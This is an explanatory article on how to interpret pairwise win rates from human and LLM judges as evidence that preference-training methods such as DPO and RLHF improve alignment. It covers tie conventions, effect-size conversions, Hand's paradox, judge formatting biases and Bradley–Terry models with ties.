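# Interpreting pairwise win rates as evidence of alignment improvements

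## What a pairwise win rate is and how alignment research uses it

A pairwise win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one language model's response to another's. The judge may be a person or another language model, called a large language model (LLM) judge. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, relies heavily on this number. When a team proposes a new way to train a model, its main evidence is often that a judge picked the new model's answers more than half the time, or more often than a rival's.

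### How a comparison runs

In a pairwise comparison, two models each respond to the same prompt, such as a post to summarise or a request for help with handwriting. A judge reads the prompt and both responses without knowing which model wrote which, then picks the better response or, in most set-ups, can call a tie. Researchers repeat this over some hundreds of prompts and score each win as 1, each tie as ½ and each loss as 0. A model's win rate is its average score. Some teams drop the ties instead, which gives a different number. At 50% the two models are level, and the margin is the distance from 50% in percentage points.

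The best-known version with human judges is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, either immediately or after chatting further. Visitors who cannot choose can click "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast with the names already showing does not count towards the rankings.

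Most research papers automate the comparison. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), each trained model and the untrained model it came from answer the same 805 instructions. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini then ranks the two anonymised answers in each pair. It is told to consider correctness, relevance and clarity, and not to favour an answer merely for its length. As a precaution, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) shows its judge each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and counts a win only if the same response wins both times. Otherwise the pair is a draw. The paper's main figure is wins plus half the draws, the same tie rule as above.

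### The training methods under comparison

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour in a second phase called post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. The next step uses preference data, where each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred.

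Developers commonly use these records in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer, and then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward while keeping it close to the original model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference records. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to supervised learning. DPO is now routine. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the open models trained with DPO, and the Jais 2 developers credit DPO with raising their own model's win rate.

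*Jais 2* calls this stage "preference alignment", a common usage that helps explain why win rates became the standard measure. The training data and the evaluation data both consist of pairs of responses with a verdict on each pair. If training on preferences is called alignment, counting preferences seems like the obvious way to measure alignment, though whether it does so is a separate question.

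### From human raters to LLM judges

The template comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and the preference labels. The main measure of success was how often labelers preferred a model's outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

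Ouyang and colleagues were more careful about what this meant than many who copied their design. They defined "aligned" as helpful, honest and harmless, and they measured truthfulness and toxicity separately instead of inferring them from the preference rate. They also wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly.

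Human labels are slow and expensive, and in 2023 LLM judges began to replace them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, used GPT-4 to compare model-written summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time. Summaries from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF work used, won 57% at their best setting. These two win rates, both measured against the human-written summaries, were much of the evidence that DPO, the simpler method, was at least as good as the older PPO.

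Shared benchmarks appeared the same year. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled 805 instructions from five existing test sets, fixed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the comparison model (the model against which a win rate is measured), and prompted commercial LLMs to imitate a pool of 13 human annotators. Simulating a thousand preference labels cost about $6, roughly a fiftieth of the price of crowdworkers. PPO raised their small LLaMA model's win rate from 44% to 55%. This work led to AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard to which outside contributors had added more than 100 models by the time of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). That paper introduced the length-controlled win rate. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, developers could raise a raw win rate by making answers longer, so the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred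 had the lengths matched. The second version of the leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2, reports both figures and uses stronger models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and GPT-4 as the comparison model, according to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024).

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) justified this practice by finding that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The finding came from Chatbot Arena votes and MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and its prompts were later used in another automatic benchmark, Arena-Hard. As *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, Arena-Hard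 uses 500 difficult Arena prompts, a GPT-4 judge, and a fixed set of baseline answers from another version of GPT-4.

### The target quantity

Nobody cares about 500 prompts for their own sake. They stand in for a larger population, and the win rate that the researchers would find over the whole of it is the target quantity. The population has more in it than prompts. A language model chooses its words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same model can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on the next. A judge's verdicts can vary too. For models A and B, the target quantity is

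W(A, B) = E[ s(x, y_A, y_B) ]

where x is a prompt from the intended population, y_A and y_B are responses that A and B might give to it, and s is the judge's score for A: 1, ½ or 0. The E stands for the average over prompts, responses and judgments together. An observed win rate is an estimate of W from a sample.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, define the value of any rule for producing responses as its expected reward over prompts and responses. A win rate is the special case in which the reward is a verdict against a named opponent. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) stresses that a win rate is defined only relative to a fixed source of rival responses.

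So are the prompts, the sampling settings, the judge and the tie rule. Change any one of them and W becomes a different quantity, sometimes very different:

- **Comparison model.** The InstructGPT model that beat GPT-3 85% of the time beat it only 71% of the time once Ouyang and colleagues put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.
- **Prompts.** DPO's 61% on Reddit posts fell to 36% when Rafailov and colleagues moved the same model to news articles, where the rival summaries were also different.
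- **Sampling.** On those news articles, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.25 took DPO from 36% to 31%.
- **Judge.** In a direct match between DPO and PPO on Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the question mentioned conciseness, and 47% when it did not.

In the last case, the two GPT-4 figures fall on opposite sides of 50%, so a few words in the judge's instructions decided which training method came out ahead. All three percentages are calculated correctly, but they estimate different quantities, and anyone who reports one has to specify which quantity it estimates.

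### Bradley–Terry scores and the Elo scale

With many models in play, a table of pairwise win rates becomes unwieldy, and leaderboards condense it into one score per model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives model A a strength s_A and model B a strength s_B, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The Elo scale, borrowed from chess, is the same curve in other units. Multiplying Bradley–Terry scores by about 174 converts them to Elo points, and a 400-point lead then means odds of 10 to 1, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *Elo Uncovered*. Equal scores mean a 50% win rate, and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

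Chess federations update Elo ratings after each game, and early LLM leaderboards did the same. This suits players, who improve or decline over time, but a released model doesn't change. Boubdir and colleagues shuffled the order of 1,000 simulated matches and found that when two models each won close to half of them, the order alone could change which one finished with the higher rating. Chiang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena replaced Elo updates with Bradley–Terry scores, which are calculated from all the votes at once.

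RLHF's reward model and DPO also commonly use this formula in training, assuming that preferences between individual responses follow a Bradley–Terry curve. A win rate between two models doesn't require that assumption because it is only an average of verdicts.

### Win rates in current alignment papers

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a typical recent claim, that its training method achieves "stronger alignment performance". As DPO training goes on, the preference pairs that a model has already learned affect it less and less. The new method adjusts one coefficient during training to keep that influence near a chosen level. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2% after ordinary DPO and 22.7% after the new method. A Qwen3 model of the same size had win rates of 17.2% and 22.1%.

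This benchmark did not compare the new model directly with the DPO model. It compared each with the same much stronger model, and each lost more than three times in four. The claim rests on the new model losing less often than the DPO model. In their appendix, Qu and colleagues also tested models that an earlier team had trained with eight different preference methods and released. They ran these on Arena-Hard with the newer gpt-4.1 as judge, because OpenAI had retired the benchmark's original judge. All eight scored below the SFT model, which had received no preference training. SFT scored 26.4% and DPO scored 16.3%. The order was reversed on AlpacaEval 2 in the main experiments, where SFT scored 6.8% and DPO scored 19.2%. Qu and colleagues say they left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation because the new scores may not be comparable with the published ones. That is a fair reason, but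 it does not explain why preference training should lower a model's score. The two benchmarks differ in prompts, judge and comparison model, so any of these could be the cause.

Some teams ask the judge a narrower question. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) want a model that can stress different values for different users, such as social justice for one and technology and economics for another. They alter the model's internal activity as it writes, then ask the judge which of two answers on climate policy puts more emphasis on a named value. With their correction, the altered model won 56.8% of comparisons on the value it was supposed to stress and 42.9% on the others. Their evidence of better control is this gap of about 14 points, compared with 5.9 without the correction. This win rate is calculated like any other,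 but a win means only that an answer stresses the value more, not that it is better.

### A 54% win rate

Suppose a team wants to show that a new training method, N, improves on a baseline, B. The team trains one model with each method and runs both models on 500 prompts, the number in Arena-Hard. For each prompt, the judge compares one response from each model. N's model wins 240 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 200. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (240 + 30) / 500, or 54%, which is 4 points above 50%.

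The authors can report that this judge, on these prompts and these responses, favoured N's model in 240 comparisons and B's in 200. They would like to go further and claim that N's model would also win on prompts they did not try, and that it won because of the method rather than one lucky training run. Above all, they would like to write in the abstract that N aligns models better than B.

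## How large an improvement a win rate describes

A win rate is an effect size, a measure of how big a difference is. Significance tests address a separate question, how sure we can be that the difference exists. Statisticians used this effect size long before language models existed. They call it the probability of superiority, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. McGraw and Wong in 1992 called it the "common language effect size". In their example, a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time. Vargha and Delaney later gave half credit for ties, which produces the familiar scoring of 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* calls the same quantity the Mann–Whitney effect, after an older test based on ranks.

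### Converting a 54% win rate

The running example's win rate of 54% (240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses) can be expressed on several other scales, some of which make the same result sound much larger.

The net win is the share of wins minus the share of losses, here (240 − 200) / 500, or 8 percentage points. It is always twice the margin and requires no assumptions beyond those of the win rate. The win ratio is wins divided by losses, 240 / 200 = 1.2. Both are common in clinical trials. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, warn that the win ratio ignores ties and can mislead when there are many. According to *Success-Odds* (2020), the ratio can rise as the measurements become less precise, when it should fall. The paper recommends giving each side half of the ties, which produces the odds,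 270 / 230 = 1.17.

Odds of 270 to 230 convert to about 28 Elo points (400 × log₁₀(270 / 230)). For a single pair of models, this is only a change of units. The 28 points predict how N's model would do against a third model only if all the models fit one Bradley–Terry curve.

The last conversion assumes the most. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose that every response has a hidden quality score, that the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the judge always picks the higher one. For two independent scores, Thomsen and colleagues give

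W = Φ( (μ_N − μ_B) / √(σ_N² + σ_B²) )

where μ and σ are each model's average and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ reaches 0.54 when the fraction in brackets is 0.10. If both models have the same standard deviation σ, the denominator is √2 × σ, so the gap between the averages is √2 × 0.10 = 0.14 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect. The height difference between men and women is about 2.

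Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions, since both models answer the same prompts and a hard prompt will tend to lower both scores. If the two scores have correlation ρ, the formula becomes W = Φ( d / √(2(1 − ρ)) ), where d is the standardised difference. A 54% win rate then means a standardised difference of 0.10 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 0.04 if it is 0.9. The figure of 0.14 is therefore probably too high for models compared on the same prompts.

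The table applies the same conversions to two results from the previous section, keeping the assumption of independence.

| Comparison | Win rate | Net win | Odds | Elo points | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N against B | 54% | 8 points | 1.17 | 28 | 0.14 |
| DPO against PPO, human judges | 58% | 16 points | 1.38 | 56 | 0.29 |
| InstructGPT against GPT-3, human judges | 85% | 70 points | 5.67 | 301 | 1.47 |

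### How often, but not by how much

None of these conversions measures how much better the winning responses were, because a win scores 1 whether the answer was barely better or vastly better.

Suppose a trustworthy quality score existed, and a new method improved the answers to 60 prompts out of 100 by 1 point each but made the other 40 worse by 5 points each. The method would win 60% of the time, which corresponds to 70 Elo points. But average quality would change by (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4 points, so choosing a model by its win rate would mean choosing the one with worse answers on average.

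The win ratio shows how much larger a model's losses would have to be than its wins to cancel them. With a ratio of 1.2, N's model is better on average only if its typical loss is less than 1.2 times as large as its typical win. For a model with an 85% win rate and no ties, the losses would have to be more than five times as large as the wins. A very high win rate therefore gives some protection against this problem, but most papers that compare training methods report win rates far below 85%.

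Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, produced the effect deliberately. They took the outputs of six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone, added long random strings to 5% of each system's outputs, and ranked the damaged and undamaged versions together. One of their measures was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an output into the correct text, so lower is better. The best system's average rose from 162 to 273, which put it behind the undamaged runner-up at 230. In a ranking built from pairwise comparisons, the damaged version stayed ahead of that runner-up. The average chrF score, which runs from 0 to 100, also hardly changed. A single ruined output can greatly raise the average edit distance, which has no upper limit, but in a pairwise comparison it can do no worse than lose. Pairwise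 rankings can therefore understate rare failures, which is a serious drawback when those failures are the dangerous ones.

### Small but consistent differences

Readers can just as easily mistake a trivial improvement for a large one. If one model's answers were better than another's by the same tiny amount on every prompt, a perfectly precise judge would give the better model a win rate of 100%. This is because a win rate depends on the average difference relative to how much the difference varies. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments whose average results differ by 1 point. The better treatment wins 76% of comparisons if individual results have a standard deviation of 1, but 64% if the standard deviation is 2. With the same average benefit, changing the spread can produce any win rate between 50% and 100%.

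Formatting is a good candidate for a difference of this kind, because a model that tends to use bullet points will use them almost everywhere. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) showed five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. The net wins for markdown were 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.40 and 0.10, which are win rates of 88%, 86%, 84%, 70% and 55% if ties count as half wins. Three of the judges preferred markdown about as consistently as human labelers had preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but it suggests that the formatting made the answers only slightly better for human readers, if at all.

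N's odds of 1.17 are low enough that a much weaker habit, using more bold text, could explain them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. After controlling for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, it found that each standard deviation of difference in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% after also controlling for length and wording. N's advantage of 17% falls between the two. This is only an association, since answers with more bold text may also be better organised. Still, the team behind N should check whether the new method mainly taught its model to use more bold.

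### Hand's paradox

A pairwise win rate compares two models' answers to the same prompt. In clinical trials, each patient usually receives only one treatment, so analysts compare treated patients with different, untreated ones. The statistician David Hand pointed out in 1992 that the treatment that wins most of these comparisons can be the worse one for most patients.

Thomsen and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients. The table gives the results each patient would have under both treatments, which researchers could not observe in a real trial. Higher numbers are better.

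| Patient | New treatment | Old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

If we compare every result in the first column with every result in the second, the old treatment wins six of the nine comparisons. This means it wins 67% of comparisons between random patients. But comparing the two results in each row shows that patients 2 and 3 both do better on the new treatment, so the old one is the worse choice for two of the three patients.

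*Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) works out, for a simple case, when a treatment that helps most people loses most random comparisons. The treatment slightly helps the majority and badly harms a minority, whose share of the population is α. People in the minority would have the best results of anyone without the treatment, and they have the worst with it. The treatment is better for a share 1 − α of individuals, but it wins a random comparison only if both patients come from the majority, which has a probability of (1 − α)². If a third of people are in the minority, the treatment helps 67% of individuals and wins 44% of random comparisons. The two measures favour opposite decisions whenever α is between about 29% and 50%. The paper recommends pairing each treated patient with the most similar untreated one.

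Evaluators of language models can avoid this paradox by giving both models the same prompt and showing both answers to the same judge. That way, one model's answers to easy prompts are never compared with the other's answers to hard prompts. The problem returns when the responses come from different prompts. For example, a company might compare user ratings of two models that served different customers, or a researcher might pool all the scores and compare every response from one model with every response from the other. Pooling can change the win rate even when it doesn't reverse the result. In another of Thomsen and colleagues' examples, a drug wins 76% of comparisons within each of two groups of patients, but only 69% when the groups are pooled.

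Even with paired comparisons, a win rate does not measure the size of the differences. In the three-patient table, the new treatment wins for two patients by 1 point each, but patient 1 loses 5 points, so the average result is 3 under the new treatment and 4 under the old one. The method that won on 60 prompts and did serious damage on 40 has a similar pattern. Thomsen and colleagues concede that any single summary has doubtful relevance in such an extreme case.

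### Pairwise verdicts or absolute scores

One way to try to keep the magnitude is to have the judge score each response separately, say from 1 to 10, and average the differences, but an LLM judge's scores may not measure magnitude either. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues this using 480 responses scored by both a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and a stronger model, GPT-5. The small judge gave exactly 0.85 out of 1 to 61% of the responses, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it gave two responses different scores, it put them in the same order as GPT-5 about 74% of the time. Sood concludes that such judges are better at comparing than at measuring, so discarding their magnitudes loses little information.

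The evidence is weaker for models of similar quality, which is the case that matters when comparing training methods. Sood also looked at 49 pairs of responses to the same prompts. The judge gave equal scores to 23 of them and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26. Eighteen of those 26 involved a model set up to be unhelpful, and the judge agreed with GPT-5 on all of these. It agreed on four of the remaining eight.

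*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) also supports the general point about scales, citing a study of several LLM judges in which the scores depended on the scoring threshold but the ranking barely changed. Pairwise comparison can also detect differences that a scale misses. When Pan and colleagues altered how strongly a model stressed particular values, pairwise judging gave win rates of 55–65%, but the strength of the alteration explained less than 3% of the variation in scores on a scale of 0 to 10.

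This sensitivity is a weakness when the small difference is irrelevant. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. Pairwise judges then changed their preference in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for judges that scored each response separately. When both responses followed the instructions equally well, pairwise judges called a tie only 2–7% of the time, while separate scores were identical 85–93% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found something similar in a small test with 29 pairs of good answers. Two older OpenAI judges regularly picked winners, although their own scores for the two answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10.

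Identical scores don't prove good judgment, because a judge that gives almost everything 0.85 would also look hard to distract. Tripathi and colleagues compared responses that followed three formatting instructions with responses that broke some of them, then made the faulty responses more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The separate scores therefore reflected real differences in quality, at least for faults that a computer program can check.

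Some of the disagreement may come from poor calibration, meaning that a judge's scores fall in the wrong place on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing papers with each other matched human scores better than rating them one at a time, but this advantage disappeared after recalibration. The advantage therefore came from where the ratings fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers.

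If two models are close and nobody can define quality precisely, a pairwise verdict is probably more informative than separate scores. If the requirement is specific enough to check, separate scores are safer and preserve some information about the size of the difference. Sood accepts that wins alone are not enough for decisions about safety thresholds or about costs and benefits, which need a common scale. Even without one, the team behind N can read through its 200 losses and notice if they are mostly wrong answers while its wins are mostly tidier phrasing.

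## How ties change the result

The running example's 54% comes from counting each of its 60 ties as half a win. Researchers use at least three other conventions, and each gives a different percentage for the same 240 wins, 60 ties and 200 losses.

| Convention | N's calculation | N's model | B's model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 240 / 500 | 48% | 40% | How often did the judge prefer this model's response? |
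| Half credit | (240 + 30) / 500 | 54% | 46% | How often would this model win if a coin toss settled every tie? |
| Ties dropped | 240 / 440 | 54.5% | 45.5% | When the judge had a preference, how often was it for this model? |
| Wins or ties | (240 + 60) / 500 | 60% | 52% | How often did the judge find this model's response at least as good? |

Under "wins or ties", both models score above 50%, so N's 60% alone doesn't show that it is ahead. Both score below 50% under "wins only", and a reader could easily mistake N's 48% for a loss. A score of 50% separates the winner from the loser only when ties get half credit or are dropped, because the two models' scores add up to 100% only under those methods.

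In a direct match, half credit and the decisive-only win rate (ties dropped) always agree about which model is ahead, but dropping ties makes the lead look larger. If t is the share of ties, then

half-credit margin = (1 − t) × decisive-only margin

With 12% ties, counting each tie as half a win rather than dropping it shrinks N's margin only from 4.5 points to 4.0. But if N had won 60 comparisons, tied 400 and lost 40, its win rate would be 52% with ties counted as half a win and 60% with ties dropped.

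The tie rule can even reverse the ranking of two methods when each is compared with the same third model rather than with the other. Suppose method X records 100 wins, 350 ties and 50 losses, while method Y records 290 wins, no ties and 210 losses. Y leads 58% to 55% if ties count as half a win, but X leads 67% to 58% if ties are dropped. Neither percentage shows that Y both wins far more often than X and loses more than four times as often.

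### Wins or ties against professionals

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, a benchmark that tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals from the relevant occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, as good or worse. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

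OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports wins and ties combined, at 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 38.8% for GPT-5. An appendix lists clear wins separately, so we can calculate ties and losses by subtraction and apply the other conventions for counting ties.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
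| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 69.8% |

OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 Thinking performs "at or above a human expert level" on these tasks. Graders preferred its work in 49.8% of comparisons and the experts' work in 29.1%. But comparing the model's 70.9% share of wins or ties with 50% exaggerates its lead, because even the experts, who won less often, had a 50.2% share of wins or ties.

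The headline score, which counts both wins and ties, rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 17.8 of those points came from ties. Turning losses into ties is an improvement, but most readers would picture more clear wins. The score also understates the difference between the two GPT-5.2 versions. Pro is only 3.2 points ahead of Thinking on wins or ties, but 10.2 points ahead on clear wins.

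The appendix has a third row, labelled "no ties", with 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three models. OpenAI does not define the label. The figures are closer to the half-credit rates than to the decisive-only rates, as would be expected if graders had been required to pick a winner in the tied cases and had split about evenly.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, and GPT-5.5 Pro 82.3%. It doesn't separate wins from ties, so the Pro version might still have more clear wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes its GDPval results from a public leaderboard and charts the win rate by default, with wins plus ties as an option. A related ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, uses an Elo scale. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 1866 points, nine more than the next model, but nobody can convert that score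 into a win rate against professionals.

"Wins or ties" is a sensible measure when a tie still saves time or money. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 Thinking did these tasks more than 11 times faster than the experts and at under 1% of the cost, so an employer gains even if the work is only equally good. But a team choosing between N and B, which cost about the same to run, gains nothing from a tie.

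### What a tie can mean

Half credit makes most sense when the two responses are equally good, for example when both give the correct date, but ties also arise in other ways.

A tie can mean that both responses are bad. Chatbot Arena has a separate button for this, but analysts lose the distinction if they merge those votes with other ties. This is a particular problem for alignment, because if both models give dangerous medical advice, each gets half a win, just as if both had answered well. Two models could both get worse without any change in the win rate between them.

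The judge may also be unable to tell which response is better, perhaps because both are long proofs that it cannot follow. A more capable judge might find a winner in each pair, and those winners might not split evenly. If N's answer were better in all 60 ties in the running example, N's win rate would be 60%. If B's answer were better in all of them, N's win rate would be 48%. The "wins only" and "wins or ties" figures, which lie on opposite sides of 50%, are therefore the limits of what a more capable judge could find, assuming that the other 440 verdicts are right.

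Some ties come from the evaluation procedure. A team may show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and record a tie if the verdict flips. This guards against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. But a judge that always chose the first response would produce only ties, and a win rate of exactly 50%, however different the two models were. Swapping also misses some uncertainty, because a judge that guessed at random would pick the same response both times in half of the pairs, and the team would count those guesses as wins and losses.

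### Equal models or easy prompts

Rating systems such as Elo treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned this using three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for draws, the predictions improved, even though draws were still among the results to predict. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo and 0.5–1.1% for three other rating systems. The absolute gains are small. On votes about search-based models, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from using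 less data.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, with draws only 4–11% less likely in the tenth of battles where it was largest.

If the team behind N added 500 prompts so easy that the judge tied every pair, half credit would cut N's win rate from 54% to 52%, while the decisive-only rate would stay at 54.5%. This is an argument for dropping ties. But if real users mostly ask easy questions, the lower figure more accurately describes how much the choice of model affects them.

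Ties also seem to be more common between closely matched models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a median tie rate of 11.4% among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. For pairs with a margin of 10 points or less among decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. Across all the pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575.

Dropping ties therefore inflates the margin most in close comparisons. At a tie rate of 11.4%, the margin is 13% larger than it would be if each model got half credit for a tie, and at 21.1% it is 27% larger. When Lee recalculated the margins with half credit, the 10th-percentile margin (which nine in ten pairs exceed) fell from 13.3 points to 10.5. Lee's main analysis deliberately drops ties, as a best case for detecting a difference between models. It includes 34 Arena pairs, only six of them near-even, so the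 21.1% is a rough figure.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues compared individual votes using each model's overall rating, while Lee compared the head-to-head records of a few heavily tested pairs. An easy prompt can make a single vote more likely to be a draw, while the closeness of two models affects how often they draw overall. The studies may also define ties differently. If one counts "both are bad" votes as ties and the other leaves them out, their tie rates will differ even on the same website.

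### Bradley–Terry models with ties

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, because its probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1. Chatbot Arena therefore counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. Two older extensions of the model give ties their own probability, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applied both to Arena votes. In the formulas below, π_A = e^(s_A) and π_B = e^(s_B), where s_A and s_B are the Bradley–Terry strengths.

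The Davidson model, from 1970, adds a third term to the denominator:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

The tie parameter ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are none, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. For equally strong models, the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν).

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that the judge perceives a difference in quality, with some random error, and calls a tie when that difference is smaller than a threshold η. With θ = e^η,

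P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (θπ_A + π_B)

and a tie has whatever probability is left. At θ = 1 the threshold is zero and ties disappear.

We can fit both models to the running example by hand. In the Davidson model, the ratio of the two strengths equals wins divided by losses, 240 / 200 = 1.2, which is a lead of 32 Elo points. The tie parameter is ν = 60 / √(240 × 200) = 0.27. Putting these values back into the formulas gives 48% wins, 12% ties and 40% losses, as observed.

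In the Rao–Kupper model, a 48% win rate means π_N / (θπ_B) = 0.48 / 0.52, and a 40% loss rate means θπ_N / π_B = 0.60 / 0.40. Solving these gives a strength ratio π_N / π_B of 1.18 and θ = 1.27. N therefore leads by 28 Elo points, and the judge calls a tie whenever it perceives a difference of less than about 42 points.

For a single pair, the Davidson model gives the same lead as dropping the ties, and Rao–Kupper gives almost exactly the same lead as giving each tie half credit. Both models fit the data exactly because each has two parameters to match two free percentages, so we cannot tell from one pair's data which lead is right.

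Data from many pairs can test both tie models. Both predict that ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, but only slowly at first. With ν = 0.27, the Davidson model predicts 12.0% ties between equal models, 11.6% at a gap of 100 Elo points and 7.3% at 400. This slow initial decline may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found so little connection between ratings and draws.

Ameli and colleagues fitted the statistical models to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. A single tie parameter for the whole site predicted ties poorly, with errors of more than 10%. They then let the threshold vary by pair, as the sum of a contribution from each model. In the Rao–Kupper version, this reduced the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair from 103.5 to 16.8. They describe their improvement as "two orders of magnitude", but these figures amount to a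 factor of about six.

The better-fitting statistical model used 2,709 parameters instead of 130 but hardly improved predictions of individual votes. The choice of statistical model also had little effect on the top of the leaderboard, although the ranks of weaker models changed more. Counting a tie as half a win is probably good enough for someone who only wants to know which model is best.

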